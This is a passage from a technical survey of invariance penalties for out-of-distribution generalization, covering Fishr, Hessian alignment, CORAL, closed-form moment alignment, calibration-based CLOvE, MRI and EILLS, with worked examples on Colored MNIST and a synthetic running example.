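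### The link to curvature

The Hessian of a large network is too expensive to compute at every training step. Ramé and colleagues use the gradient variance as a substitute for its diagonal, on the basis of three approximations. For the head of a two-class classifier, we can write out each quantity. Let q be the true probability of class 1 given the features, in one environment. The diagonal entries for feature k are:

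- **Hessian:** E[p(1 − p)zₖ²].
- **Fisher information:** the average squared gradient when the labels come from the model's own predictions. This is also E[p(1 − p)zₖ²].
- **Empirical Fisher information:** the average squared gradient with the real labels, which is E[(q(1 − q) + (p − q)²)zₖ²].
- **Gradient variance:** the empirical Fisher information minus the square of the mean gradient.

Replacing the Hessian with the Fisher information is exact for this head and approximate for earlier layers. Replacing the model's labels with real ones requires p = q, meaning that the predicted probabilities must be correct in each environment. Subtracting the squared mean changes the result unless the mean gradient is zero. Ramé and colleagues acknowledge that theory does not fully justify using the real labels.

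As evidence, they report that the gradient variances and the Hessian diagonal point in almost the same direction on Colored MNIST, with a cosine similarity above 0.9999 for the head and above 0.996 for the whole network. Cosine similarity ignores scale, so it can't show whether the two quantities change by the same factor from one environment to another.

Gradient variance and curvature can behave quite differently. Take a classifier that uses only colour, coded as ±1, and gives a probability of 85% to the label that the colour suggests. This is the best such classifier on the pooled Colored MNIST training data. Its Hessian is 0.85 × 0.15 = 0.1275 in both training environments. Its gradient variance is q(1 − q), where q is the fraction of images in which colour agrees with the label. This is 0.16 in the environment with 80% agreement and 0.09 in the one with 90%. Fishr therefore penalises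 the colour classifier, but a penalty on differences in the Hessian would not. Fishr detects the spurious feature because the predicted probability, though correct for the pooled data, is wrong in each environment, so the gradient variance is not a good approximation to the Hessian there.

Ramé and colleagues also measured the squared distance between the two environments' Hessian diagonals during training. It was 0.29 for ERM and 0.00027 for Fishr. The Hessians became similar under Fishr, but this doesn't show that their similarity made the network ignore colour, because a network that reads only the digit would have equal Hessians anyway.

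### The link to inconsistency

The last step explains why similar Hessians might be desirable. Parascandolo and colleagues, who proposed AND-mask, had defined an inconsistency score for a solution θ*. The weights can move away from θ* as long as the risk in environment A stays within ε of its starting value. The score is the largest difference |R_B(θ) − R_A(θ*)| over all weights θ reached this way and all pairs of environments A and B. It is high if weight changes that barely affect the risk in A greatly increase the risk in B.

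Ramé and colleagues simplify this score under three assumptions:

- θ* is a minimum of the risk in every environment.
- Each risk is exactly quadratic around θ* and curves upwards in every direction.
- ε is small enough relative to any gap between the risks at θ*.

The score is then the maximum, over pairs of environments, of

R_B(θ*) − R_A(θ*) + max ½·δᵀH_Bδ,

where the inner maximum is over all changes δ with ½·δᵀH_Aδ ≤ ε. If the Hessians are also diagonal, the inner maximum is ε times the largest ratio of a curvature in B to the same curvature in A. For curvatures of 0.05 in A and 1 in B, the ratio is 20, so a change that raises the risk in A by 0.01 raises it in B by 0.2. Equal risks and equal Hessians reduce the whole score to ε.

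This argument assumes that one set of weights is optimal in every environment, which IRM is designed to achieve but Fishr doesn't enforce. The score compares only the training environments, so a low value does not limit the risk in a new one.

### Fishr on the running example

With a scalar head fixed at 1 and squared loss, the gradient for one example is 2(f − Y)f. For f = X1 it is −2Z1X1, which has variance 4nv. For f = X2 it is 2Z2X2, which has variance 4[s(v + n) + 2s²]. The table also gives the penalty when the head includes a bias, whose gradient, 2(f − Y), has variance equal to four times the risk.

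| Shift | Predictor | Gradient variance in the two environments | Fishr penalty | Penalty including the bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feature-noise | X1 | 4 and 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Feature-noise | X2 | 16 and 160 | 5,184 | 5,220 |
| Label-noise | X1 | 4 and 16 | 36 | 72 |
| Label-noise | ERM | 5.2 and 12.3 | 12.6 | 12.8 |
| Label-noise | X2 | 16 and 28 | 36 | 36 |
| Input | X1 | 4 and 16 | 36 | 36 |
| Input | ERM, (X1 + X2)/2 | 3 and 9 | 9 | 9 |
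| Input | X2 | 16 and 28 | 36 | 36 |

Under the feature-noise shift, the gradient variance rises with s for every predictor that uses X2. Only multiples of X1 have zero penalty, and among them X1 itself has the lowest average loss. Fishr's penalty, like V-REx's, is very flat near X1. For a small weight b on X2 and a weight of 1 − b on X1, it is about 144b⁴, compared with 2.25b⁴ for V-REx, so Fishr also shrinks b gradually.

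Ramé and colleagues found a similar partial effect on a four-feature classification task designed by Shi and colleagues. ERM gave two spurious features weights of 3.3 each and the invariant feature a weight of 2.8. Fishr lowered the spurious weights to 1.2 and 2.0. This raised test accuracy from 57% to 93%, but the model still used the spurious features.

Under the label-noise shift, the penalty is the same for X1 and X2, so it does not favour the cause. Adding the bias favours X2, because only the risk of X1 changes. X2 also has the lower average loss. The ERM predictor has a lower penalty than either variable alone, and without the bias only the zero predictor has no penalty. A very large penalty weight would therefore push the model towards always predicting zero.

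Under the input shift, Fishr penalises the predictor (X1 + X2)/2, although it is the best one in both environments and has equal risks and a mean gradient of zero. V-REx and IGA do not penalise it. The gradient is the error multiplied by the output, so its variance rises when the outputs spread out more, even if the errors stay the same. Again, only the zero predictor has no penalty without the bias, and every predictor is penalised when the bias is included.

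If the head has a separate weight for each feature, the penalty also pushes the network to discard X2, even when X2's weight is already zero. For the representation (X1, cX2) and the head (1, 0), the gradient for the second weight is −2cZ1X2. Under the feature-noise shift, this gradient's variance rises from 16c² to 28c², which adds a penalty of 36c⁴. The penalty falls smoothly to zero as c shrinks to zero.

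### Aligning the Hessians directly

In *Understanding Hessian Alignment for Domain Generalization*, Hemati, Zhang and colleagues (2023) penalise differences between environments in both the Hessian of the head and the mean gradient. They motivate this with a bound on how well a classifier transfers from a training environment to a new one.

The bound compares a head's excess risk over the best head in each environment. It assumes that the same head θ* is optimal in both environments, and that moving away from θ* raises each risk by at least (μ/2)‖θ − θ*‖² for some positive constant μ. The derivation has three steps:

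1. If a head θ has an excess risk of at most ε in the training environment, then ‖θ − θ*‖² is at most 2ε/μ.
2. The gradient at θ* is zero in both environments, so near θ* the excess risk in each is approximately ½(θ − θ*)ᵀH(θ − θ*), where H is that environment's Hessian.
3. The excess risk in the new environment therefore exceeds the one in training by at most (ε/μ)·‖H_new − H_train‖, plus smaller terms. The norm here is the largest factor by which the matrix can stretch a vector.

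The bound limits how much small errors in the head can raise the risk. For the predictor wX1 in the running example, the best w is always 1 and the excess risk is (w − 1)²v. If training ends at w = 1.1, the excess risk is 0.01 in the environment with v = 1 and 0.04 in the one with v = 4. At w = 1, it is zero in both environments, however different their Hessians.

The new environment is unavailable during training, so Hemati and colleagues reduce the differences between the training environments instead. They add the gradient term because the bound assumes a shared optimum, which Hessian alignment alone does not provide.

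#### Two ways to estimate the Hessian

Their cheaper estimate multiplies each environment's Hessian Hₑ by its mean gradient gₑ, and penalises the variance of the products between environments. The gradient of ‖gₑ‖ with respect to the weights is Hₑgₑ/‖gₑ‖, so

Hₑgₑ = ‖gₑ‖·∇‖gₑ‖.

Penalising differences between the environments' Hessian-gradient products takes two rounds of backpropagation and never requires building the Hessian. However, equal products imply equal Hessians only if the gradients are also close to each other and not zero. As training converges, the gradients shrink, and so does the penalty. On Colored MNIST, the distance between the environments' Hessians rose slightly late in training under this method.

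The other estimate uses Hutchinson's method to find the Hessian's diagonal. Let r be a vector of random signs, each +1 or −1 with equal probability. Component i of Hr, multiplied by rᵢ, is

Hᵢᵢ + Σⱼ≠ᵢ Hᵢⱼrᵢrⱼ.

The products rᵢrⱼ average to zero for i ≠ j, which leaves the diagonal entry Hᵢᵢ. Hr is the gradient of gᵀr, so computing it again doesn't require building H. The diagonal estimate does not shrink with the gradients, but Hemati and colleagues needed 100 random vectors per environment. On Colored MNIST, training took about four times as long as ERM, compared with 2.6 times for the Hessian-gradient product and 1.7 times for Fishr.

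### The Hessian does not depend on the labels

Hemati and colleagues worked out what each penalty compares when the head is linear. The table gives the two-class case, using the symbols above.

| Method | What it compares between environments | Uses the labels |
|---|---|---|
| V-REx | Average loss | Yes |
| IGA and Fish | Averages of p − y and (p − y)zₖ | Yes |
| Fishr | Variances of p − y and (p − y)zₖ | Yes |
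| Hessian term | Averages of p(1 − p), p(1 − p)zₖ and p(1 − p)zⱼzₖ | No |
| CORAL | Covariances of zⱼ and zₖ | No |

The Hessian depends on the features and predictions but not on the labels. It can therefore show that the distribution of the features or predictions has changed, but it can't show directly that a feature's relationship to the label has changed.

On Colored MNIST, a predictor that uses only colour can have nearly the same Hessian in every environment, because both colours are about equally common in each. In the two-bit version of the task, let the predictor be w₁·digit + w₂·colour. With squared loss and a scalar head, the Hessian is 2(w₁² + w₂² + 2ab·w₁w₂), where a and b are the correlations of digit and colour with the label. Only b changes between environments, so the Hessians are equal if the predictor uses only the digit or only colour. Colour predicts the label better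 in training, so the colour-only predictor has the lower average loss.

An experiment by Hemati and colleagues is consistent with this calculation. When they removed the gradient term and aligned only the Hessian diagonals, accuracy was 84.9% in training and 9.8% at test. A classifier that used only colour would score 85% and 10%. ERM reached 14.0% at test, so the Hessian term alone removed what little use the network made of the digit. With the gradient term included, test accuracy was 74.0%. The Hessian-gradient product, which does depend on the labels through the gradient, reached 53.3% alone. Hemati and colleagues suggest that the 9.8% arose instead because they took the penalty weight from a search for the best IRMv1 settings.

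The Hessian term was more useful on PACS. With sketches as the test environment, the Hessian term alone gave 79.4% accuracy, the gradient term alone gave 77.0%, and both together gave 81.4%. The PACS environments differ mainly in how the images look, so matching the features is more relevant.

### CORAL

The Hessian term resembles an older penalty on the features themselves. Sun and Saenko (2016), in *Deep CORAL*, penalised the difference between two environments' feature covariance matrices C₁ and C₂. For d features, the penalty is

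‖C₁ − C₂‖²/(4d²),

where the squared norm is the sum of the squared entries. They designed it for domain adaptation, in which unlabelled data from the test environment are available during training. Applied to pairs of training environments, it becomes an invariance penalty that needs no test data.

Sun and Saenko point out that a network could make the penalty zero by mapping every input to the same point. The classification loss prevents this, since such features would be useless for prediction. But the network can still keep a spurious feature whose own distribution is stable, because the penalty ignores the labels. Ramé and colleagues give this as the reason CORAL fails on Colored MNIST.

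#### The running example

For squared loss and a scalar head, the Hessian is 2E[f²]. Every variable in the running example has mean zero, so E[f²] is also the variance that CORAL compares, and the two penalties differ only by a constant factor. The table gives the Hessians in the two environments.

| Shift | X1 | X2 | (X1 + X2)/2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feature-noise | 2 and 2 | 6 and 12 | 3 and 4.5 |
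| Label-noise | 2 and 2 | 6 and 12 | 3 and 4.5 |
| Input | 2 and 8 | 6 and 12 | 3 and 9 |

Under the first two shifts, the Hessians are equal only if the weight on X2 is zero, so a strong penalty leads to a predictor that uses only X1. One of these is the label-noise shift, where V-REx, IGA and Fishr all fail. Label noise changes the errors of predictions from X1 but not the distribution of X1, and it changes the distribution of X2 because X2 is an effect of Y. For X1, the gradient variance is 4nv and the Hessian is 2v, so label noise changes the gradient variance but not the curvature.

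The input shift has the opposite effect. For f = aX1 + bX2, the Hessian is 2[(a + b)²v + b²(n + s)], which is the same in both environments only if a + b = 0. The best such predictor is (X2 − X1)/2, in which X1 cancels out, leaving only noise. Its risks are 1.5 and 4.5, compared with 1 for X1 and 0.5 for (X1 + X2)/2. Adding the gradient term does not help, because the scalar head's gradient is zero in both environments. A strong penalty therefore removes the causal signal because its variance changed, and keeps the spurious variable.

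### Closed-form moment alignment

Chen and colleagues compute the Hessian exactly instead of estimating it. Their method, closed-form moment alignment, minimises the average risk plus two penalties, one on the variance of the mean gradients and one on the variance of the Hessians:

minimise (1/m)·Σₑ [ Rₑ + α‖gₑ − ḡ‖² + β‖Hₑ − H̄‖² ].

For a linear head with cross-entropy loss, formulas give both derivatives without extra backpropagation. If x is an example's feature vector and p is now the vector of predicted class probabilities, the example's Hessian is

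(diag(p) − ppᵀ) ⊗ xxᵀ,

where diag(p) is the matrix with p on its diagonal, and ⊗ multiplies every entry of the first matrix by the whole of the second. Averaging over the examples gives Hₑ.

With C classes and d features, this matrix has (Cd)² entries. Storing it for OfficeHome, a set of images in 65 classes, took about 75 GB. Chen and colleagues avoid this by expanding the squared norm into products of pairs of Hessians. Writing Aᵢ for diag(pᵢ) − pᵢpᵢᵀ, the product for examples i and j is

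trace(AᵢAⱼ)·(xᵢᵀxⱼ)².

The calculation then needs no matrix larger than C × C or d × d, and memory use fell to under 14 GB. However, every pair of examples needs a separate calculation. On PACS, a training step took 0.73 seconds with the full matrix and 1.17 seconds with the pairwise version. Hutchinson's method took 7.33 seconds, and ERM took 0.36 seconds.

#### Bounding transfer with higher derivatives

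The theorem behind the method extends the bound of Hemati and colleagues to several training environments and to derivatives of any order. It assumes that one head θ* is optimal in every training environment, that the risks are strongly convex with constant μ, and that the new environment is a mixture of the training environments. Consider all heads whose excess risk is at most ε in every training environment, and let δ = 2ε/μ. The theorem bounds how much larger their excess risk can be in the new environment than in a reference distribution central to the training environments. The bound is the largest value, over pairs of training environments i and j, of

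Σₙ (δ^(n/2)/n!)·‖∇ⁿRᵢ(θ*) − ∇ⁿRⱼ(θ*)‖, for n from 2 to N,

plus terms that shrink faster than δ^(N/2). Here ∇ⁿR is the array of all nth derivatives of the risk. The sum starts at 2 because the first derivatives are zero at a shared optimum.

If the environments don't share an optimum, the bound also includes a gradient term of order √δ and a term for how far θ* falls short of each environment's own best head. When δ is small, the gradient term is larger than the Hessian term. Chen and colleagues conclude that training should make the gradients small as well as equal, as IRMv1's penalty does.

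Their experiment on CelebA, a set of celebrity photographs, seems to support the theory. When they switched on the Hessian and gradient penalties together, the differences between the Hessians dropped sharply, and accuracy on the worst-performing group rose. However, the gradient penalty had 50 times the weight of the Hessian penalty, so the experiment does not isolate the Hessian penalty's effect.

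#### Derivatives and feature moments

The theory also explains the resemblance to CORAL. The output of a linear head depends on the features x only through their product with the weights, so each derivative with respect to the weights adds another factor of x. For a two-class head, the nth derivative of the loss on one example is the array of all n-fold products of the features, multiplied by a number that depends on p (and, for n = 1, on the label). The average of this derivative over examples is a weighted nth moment of the features. Chen and colleagues call this a duality between feature moments and the derivatives of the head.

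With squared loss, each example's Hessian is xxᵀ up to a constant factor, so aligning the Hessians means aligning the features' second moments. Cross-entropy also weights each example's xxᵀ by p(1 − p), which is largest when the predicted probability p is near 1/2. CORAL weights all examples equally and subtracts the means, so it only approximates Hessian alignment. On VLCS, which combines photographs from four collections, closed-form moment alignment reduced the differences in the features' first and second moments more than Fishr or ERM.

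### When the new environment is not a mixture

If the new environment is a mixture of the training environments, its risk is a weighted average of theirs, with nonnegative weights that add up to 1. The same is true of every derivative of the risk. The new environment's Hessian therefore differs from any training environment's Hessian by at most the largest difference between two training Hessians. Chen and colleagues use this to obtain a bound without any data from the new environment.

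Colored MNIST violates the assumption because colour agrees with the label in between 80% and 90% of the images in any mixture of its training environments, but in only 10% of the test images.

Chen and colleagues defend the assumption on the grounds that a mixture of enough Gaussians can approximate any smooth distribution. That result holds when the Gaussians can be chosen freely, but here the components are the few environments in the training data. They list the assumption as a limitation and note that it may be impossible to check in practice.

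Part of the argument would still hold if negative weights were allowed. Weights of 8 and −7 reproduce Colored MNIST's test environment. With these weights, the test Hessian would equal the training Hessians if those were exactly equal. Otherwise, it would differ from the Hessian of the 80% environment by seven times the difference between the training Hessians.

However, equal Hessians would not be enough to exclude colour. For a predictor that multiplies colour by a weight w, the squared-loss Hessian is 2 in all three environments, but the best w is 0.6 and 0.8 in the two training environments and −0.8 at test, so the predictor still fails. Colour is excluded by the assumption that one head is optimal in every training environment, which the Hessian penalty does nothing to enforce.

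When the mixture assumption holds, there is little reason to avoid colour. A colour classifier is right 80% to 90% of the time in every mixture of the training environments, while a classifier that reads digits perfectly is right 75% of the time. The theorem therefore supports making a classifier robust to changes in the proportions of known environments more than it supports removing spurious features.

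### Going beyond second order

The theorem suggests matching third and higher derivatives too, but Chen and colleagues did not test anything above second order. They describe the benefit of doing so as an open question, and even the second-order penalty takes a lot of compute. *Correlation Alignment for Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* (2016) had already raised the corresponding concern about CORAL, that second-order statistics may miss higher-order structure in the data, but it reports that CORAL works fairly well in practice.

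The formulas give some reasons to expect limited gains from matching higher derivatives. The bound multiplies the nth term by δ^(n/2)/n!, so higher terms matter less as the head approaches its optimum. With squared loss, the third and higher derivatives are all zero because the risk is exactly quadratic in the head's weights. With cross-entropy, they can reveal changes in the shape of the feature distribution that leave its weighted second moments unchanged. But the label appears only in the first derivative. In Colored MNIST, a classifier that uses only colour has the same distribution of features and predictions in every environment, so its second and higher derivatives are equal across environments, and matching more of them would not help to reject it.

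## Penalties on calibration and on the errors left after prediction

Unlike the curvature penalties, the four criteria in this section all compare predictions with labels. For a predictor f, they require the following.

| Criterion | Condition in every environment |
|---|---|
| Calibration | The mean of Y at each value of f equals that value |
| Reciprocal criterion | The mean of f at each value of Y is the same as in the other environments |
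| Residual correlation | The error Y − f is uncorrelated with every variable that f uses |
| Cramér-von Mises | The mean squared error is the same at every value of f |

### Calibration in every environment

A classifier is calibrated if its probabilities match real frequencies. For example, 90% of the patients to whom it assigns a 90% probability of illness should be ill. *On Calibration and Out-of-domain Generalization* (Wald, Feder and colleagues, 2021) proposes requiring this in each training environment separately. Suppose 85% of the patients assigned a 90% probability are ill in one hospital and 95% in another. The classifier may be calibrated on the pooled data, but the features that lead it to predict 90% have a different relationship to illness in each hospital.

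The condition is

E[Y | f(X) = α, environment e] = α,

for every environment e and every value α that f takes there.

Wald and colleagues call a classifier f invariant if the mean label at each output is the same in every environment, even if that mean differs from the output. A classifier calibrated in every environment is therefore invariant. Conversely, replacing each output α of an invariant f with g(α), the mean label shared across environments at that output, calibrates f in every environment. This replacement cannot raise the squared error in any environment, because the mean is the best single prediction for a group of examples. Calibration in every environment is thus the exact IRM condition applied to the network's final output.

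This condition is stricter than IRMv1's. In the two-bit counterexample of Kamath and colleagues, the errors of the predictor that uses colour cancel in the IRMv1 penalty, but each error violates calibration. Wald and colleagues show that calibration leads to the predictor that uses the digit in this problem.

#### How many environments calibration needs

Their main theorem covers linear classifiers on features that are Gaussian within each class. Let w be the weights, and let μₑ and Σₑ be the class mean and covariance of the features in environment e, with the two class means at μₑ and −μₑ. Calibration requires the ratio

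wᵀμₑ / wᵀΣₑw

to be the same in every environment. Each environment adds one equation. With d spurious features and more than 2d environments, the equations force the weights on all the spurious features to be zero, except in degenerate cases. If the spurious features are independent with equal variances within each environment, d + 2 environments are enough. This is one more than IRM needs in the same model, because IRM also minimises the loss, which rules out some of the remaining solutions.

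A second theorem covers regression with c causal features whose distribution changes between environments. If there are more than c + d + 1 environments and they differ enough, a calibrated linear predictor must use the correct causal coefficients and ignore the spurious features. Both theorems assume unlimited data, and Wald and colleagues treat them as motivation for the method rather than a full justification for using it with deep networks.

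#### The kernel penalty

To turn calibration into a penalty, Wald and colleagues adapted an existing measure for a single dataset. Let rᵢ be the classifier's confidence on example i, meaning the probability it gives to its predicted class. Let cᵢ be 1 if the prediction is right and 0 if it is wrong. The penalty for an environment with m examples is

(1/m²)·Σᵢⱼ (cᵢ − rᵢ)(cⱼ − rⱼ)·k(rᵢ, rⱼ), where k(r, r′) = exp(−2.5(r − r′)²).

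The kernel k is 1 for two examples with equal confidence and falls as their confidences move apart. If the classifier is overconfident at some level, cᵢ − rᵢ is negative on average there, and the products for pairs of such examples have a positive sum. If accuracy matches confidence at every level, the products average to zero. The full objective, CLOvE (calibration loss over environments), adds λ times the sum of these penalties to the ordinary training loss.

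For example, the colour classifier for Colored MNIST that always has 85% confidence is 80% accurate in one training environment and 90% accurate in the other, so with unlimited data its penalty is 0.05² = 0.0025 in each. A classifier that reads the digits perfectly and has 75% confidence has no penalty.

The formula is slightly weaker than the definition because it uses confidence, so overconfidence in one class can offset underconfidence in the other at the same confidence level.

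#### Calibration on the running example

In the running example, the mean of Y given a linear predictor's output f is a slope times f, and calibration requires that slope to be 1. For X1, the slope is 1 in every environment. For X2, the slope changes under every shift, for example from 2/3 to 5/6 under the label-noise shift, so no rescaling of X2 is calibrated in both environments. Under the label-noise shift, the ERM predictor has slopes of 0.85 and 1.09, so its outputs are too large in magnitude in the first environment and too small in the second.

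The IRMv1 penalty is also zero exactly when the slope is 1, so the two criteria agree on this example. With a large penalty weight, both lead to X1 under the feature-noise and label-noise shifts, and to (X1 + X2)/2 under the input shift. Calibration is the stronger condition only when the mean of Y is not a straight-line function of the prediction, as in the two-bit problem.

A penalty tolerates label noise only if it checks just the mean. For regression, Wald and colleagues also require the model to predict the variance of Y correctly. Under the label-noise shift, the variance of Y around X1 rises from 1 to 4, so a model that uses X1 with a single variance estimate would fail this stricter test.

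#### Experiments with calibration

Wald and colleagues tested their method on datasets from WILDS, a collection of real tasks with natural environments. They trained models in the usual way, then compared three corrections. The first rescales the outputs to improve calibration on pooled validation data, the second rescales them to minimise the squared error in the worst environment, and the third fine-tunes the top layers with CLOvE. The table gives accuracies in percent, averaged over four runs, for models first trained with ERM.

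| Task | No correction | Pooled rescaling | Worst-case rescaling | CLOvE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Land use from satellite images, worst unseen region | 32.6 | 33.1 | 37.2 | 44.2 |
| Tumours in tissue images, unseen hospital | 66.7 | 71.2 | 71.2 | 75.8 |
| Toxic comments, average over demographic groups | 63.7 | 77.0 | 79.0 | 80.4 |

Invariance can't explain all of these large gains, because pooled rescaling, which ignores the environments, achieves half of CLOvE's gain on tumours and most of its gain on toxic comments. Both are two-class tasks, where rescaling mainly moves the threshold between the classes. All three corrections also used validation data that the original models had not trained on. The main results include no model fine-tuned on the same data without the penalty, so they don't show how much of the remaining gain comes from calibration.

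Calibration error also predicted test accuracy well on Colored MNIST. Across 300 models trained with ERM, IRMv1 or CLOvE, the correlation between average calibration error in the training environments and accuracy in the test environment was −0.92. The correlation between the IRMv1 penalty and test accuracy was −0.59.

Multicalibration, a related idea from fairness research, requires a predictor to stay calibrated under many reweightings of the data. *Bridging Multicalibration and Out-of-distribution Generalization Beyond Covariate Shift* (2024) proves that, for a suitable class of reweightings, a multicalibrated predictor is invariant across environments in which some representation keeps the same joint distribution with the label.

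### The prediction's mean given the label

Calibration fixes the mean label at each prediction. Huh and Baidya (2022), in *The Missing Invariance Principle Found*, proposed the reverse condition, which fixes the mean prediction at each label:

E[f(X) | Y = y] is the same in every environment, for every y.

They call it MRI and describe it as the reciprocal twin of IRM. Their practical version, MRI-v1, instead requires a single number, E[f·Y], to be the same in every environment. With two environments, the penalty is half the squared difference between the two values.

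Huh and Baidya argue that IRM loses its meaning when simplified. For squared loss, the exact condition is that the mean label at each output equals that output. IRMv1 requires only that E[f·Y] = E[f²] in each environment. Because E[f²] can vary between environments, this condition no longer keeps any one quantity constant across them. MRI-v1 compares the environments directly and has no E[f²] term.

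#### Where the reciprocal criterion succeeds

In the two-bit counterexample, the values of E[f·Y] for f = w₁·digit + w₂·colour are 0.8w₁ + 0.6w₂ and 0.8w₁ + 0.5w₂, which are equal only if w₂ = 0. The predictors that meet this condition form a line, and the loss has one minimum on it, at the correct answer, w₁ = 0.8. The zero predictor also meets the condition, but training can move away from it along the line without penalty.

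Huh and Baidya solved a similar problem in which the label is an angle. One feature equals the label with probability 0.75 in every environment and is otherwise random. A spurious feature equals the label with probability 1 in one training environment and 0.8 in the other. As in the two-bit counterexample, IRMv1 selects a predictor that uses the spurious feature, because that predictor has an average training risk of 0.29, compared with 0.44 for the invariant predictor. Requiring the IRMv1 gradient to be equal in both environments, rather than zero in each, does not help, because a spurious solution still has the lowest risk. In their simulations, gradient descent usually missed the invariant solution with IRMv1 but reached it from every starting point with MRI-v1.

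They also prove that, for linear predictors, MRI-v1 removes all d spurious features if there are more than d environments and the average products of the spurious features with the label vary enough across environments. Unlike the corresponding result for IRM by Rosenfeld and colleagues, this one does not require Gaussian noise.

#### Where it fails

The reciprocal criterion assumes that the label and the invariant features each have the same distribution in every environment. The running example shows how much the criterion depends on this assumption.

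| Shift | Mean of X1 given Y, in the two environments | Mean of X2 given Y, in the two environments |
|---|---|---|
| Feature-noise | Y/2 and Y/2 | Y and Y |
| Label-noise | Y/2 and Y/5 | Y and Y |
| Input | Y/2 and 4Y/5 | Y and Y |

X2 is Y plus independent noise, so its mean given Y is always Y. The feature-noise shift changes only the spread of X2 around Y, and the criterion never detects X2 because it depends on the mean. The assumption holds under this shift and every linear predictor meets the condition, so the method reduces to ERM.

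Under the other two shifts, the variance of Y rises from 2 to 5 and the assumption fails. Only multiples of X2 meet the exact condition, and the best is (7/9)X2. MRI-v1 no longer agrees with the exact condition. Requiring equal values of E[f·Y] gives the correct answer, X1, only by luck under the label-noise shift, and under the input shift it gives (X2 − X1)/2, which contains only noise.

The method works when the strength of the spurious relationship changes but the label's distribution stays the same. If X2 were Y plus noise in one environment and 2Y plus noise in the other, E[f·Y] would be equal in both environments only for predictors that ignore X2. Flipping more of the colours in Colored MNIST has a similar effect, because it lowers the average agreement between colour and label.

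#### Experiments with the reciprocal criterion

Huh and Baidya created images of two overlapping waves, in which the direction of the coarse wave is the invariant feature and the direction of the fine wave is spurious. They also used the original Colored MNIST and a variant in which digits predict the label 90% of the time and colour predicts it 100% or 80% of the time in training. The table gives test accuracies in percent. The reference model is trained with ERM on data in which the spurious feature is unrelated to the label.

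| Task | ERM | IRMv1 | MRI-v1 | Reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waves, two classes | 50 | 77 | 86 | 86 |
| Original Colored MNIST | 10 | 66 | 65 | 74 |
| Colored MNIST with more reliable digits | 80 | 91 | 90 | 94 |

These figures for IRMv1 and MRI-v1 come from an optimiser that adjusts a multiplier on each constraint during training. With an ordinary squared penalty, IRMv1 often collapsed to the zero predictor and scored 52%, 23% and 52%, while MRI-v1 scored 85%, 63% and 86%.

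The models in the last row of the table also differ in test loss in a way that accuracy does not reflect. The loss was 0.47 for IRMv1, 0.29 for MRI-v1 and 0.24 for the reference model. As in the two-bit counterexample, relying on colour can distort a predictor's confidence without changing its accuracy.

MRI-v1 did not improve accuracy on natural photographs. On two-class versions of VLCS and of Terra Incognita, a set of wildlife photographs, it reached 71% and 36%, compared with 75% and 39% for ERM. Huh and Baidya suggest that these environments overlap too little for either invariance method to work.

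### Errors uncorrelated with the chosen variables

In regression, the errors of a correct causal model should be uncorrelated with the causes it uses. They may be correlated with other variables, such as effects of Y. Fan, Fang and colleagues (2023), in *Environment Invariant Linear Least Squares*, built a penalty on this distinction. For a linear predictor f with coefficients βⱼ, their method, EILLS, minimises

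Σₑ Rₑ + γ·Σⱼ 1{βⱼ ≠ 0}·Σₑ (Eₑ[(Y − f)Xⱼ])².

The indicator 1{βⱼ ≠ 0} is 1 if the predictor uses variable j and 0 otherwise. If the penalty is zero, the coefficients are the best ones for the chosen variables in every environment.

The expectation in the formula is minus half the derivative of the risk with respect to βⱼ. EILLS therefore uses the same gradients as IGA, but requires them to be zero and ignores those of unused variables. IRMv1 also ignores unused variables, but it adds up the remaining derivatives, weighted by the coefficients, before squaring. EILLS squares each one separately, so they can't cancel. In the two-bit counterexample, the errors of the predictor that uses colour have correlations of 0.016 with the digit and −0.031 with colour in the first environment, and 0.043 and −0.081 in the second. IRMv1's weighted sums are zero, but the EILLS penalty is about 0.01.

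#### EILLS on the running example

In the label-noise shift, the errors of the predictor X1 are Z1, which is uncorrelated with X1, so its penalty is zero. The errors are correlated with X2, but this adds no penalty because the predictor does not use X2. The predictor X2 has a penalty of 2, because the average product of its error and X2 is −1 in both environments. The ERM predictor has a penalty of 0.37. X1 has a higher average loss than either of these predictors, so it minimises the objective only if γ is large enough for the penalties to outweigh the difference. The strongest competitor is a multiple of X2, and X1 beats it once γ exceeds about 17.

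EILLS also selects X1 under the feature-noise shift. Under the input shift, (X1 + X2)/2 has zero penalty and the lowest loss, so EILLS selects it, as IRMv1 does.

The indicator makes the penalty discontinuous. Under the label-noise shift, giving X2 a tiny coefficient raises the penalty from 0 to about 17, because the penalty then includes the correlation between Z1 and X2. Gradient descent cannot handle such a jump, so finding the minimum requires comparing different sets of variables.

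#### The guarantee

Fan and colleagues assume only that the mean of Y given the important variables is the same linear function in every environment, though the noise level may change. They call a variable spurious if its average product with the noise in Y, pooled over environments, is not zero. If every set of variables that contains a spurious one has different best coefficients in at least two environments, and γ is large enough, the objective's only minimum is at the correct coefficients. Two environments can be enough, however many variables there are.

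The required γ depends on how large the average bias from the spurious variables is relative to how much that bias varies between environments. If camels stand on sand in 90% of one collection of photographs and 60% of another, a moderate γ may be enough. If the figures are 90% and 89%, γ must be much larger, and the method needs more data.

In one of their examples, the condition fails even though the environments clearly differ. Let X1 and the noise in Y both have variance 1/2, and let X2 be c times Y plus noise of variance 1. The best slope on X2 alone is c/(c² + 1), which is 2/5 for both c = 2 and c = 1/2. In two environments with these values of c, X2 therefore satisfies the condition as well as X1 does. The loss averaged over the two environments is also 0.5 for both X1 and X2, so it does not separate them either.

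When the problem is well behaved, the error in the estimated coefficients is of order √(p/(nm)) + p/n, where p is the number of variables, n is the number of examples per environment and m is the number of environments. With few environments, this matches the usual rate for linear regression without spurious variables.

#### Testing EILLS

Fan and colleagues simulated 12 variables and two environments. Y had three direct causes, and three of its descendants were spurious. They fixed γ at 20 and averaged over 500 repetitions. The squared error in the coefficients was near 4 for pooled least squares, regardless of sample size. For EILLS it was about 0.1 with 200 examples per environment and kept falling as the sample grew.

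They also compared EILLS with invariant causal prediction, IRM and anchor regression, a method that penalises errors explained by an outside variable. They gave these methods the best possible hyperparameters, which a user would not know, but invariant causal prediction still failed to select the true causes with 1,000 examples, and the other two stayed close to pooled least squares. Too large a γ harmed EILLS. In one run with 300 examples, EILLS dropped two of the three causes when γ was above about 4,000, because sampling error alone made their penalties positive.

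### Why exact invariance is hard to find

Fan and colleagues' algorithm takes time that grows exponentially with the number of variables. Checking one set of variables requires only a least-squares fit in each environment, but 50 variables have about 10¹⁵ subsets. In *Fundamental Computational Limits in Pursuing Invariant Causal Prediction and Invariance-Guided Regularization*, Gu, Fang and colleagues (2025) proved that no algorithm can avoid this kind of growth in every case unless P = NP.

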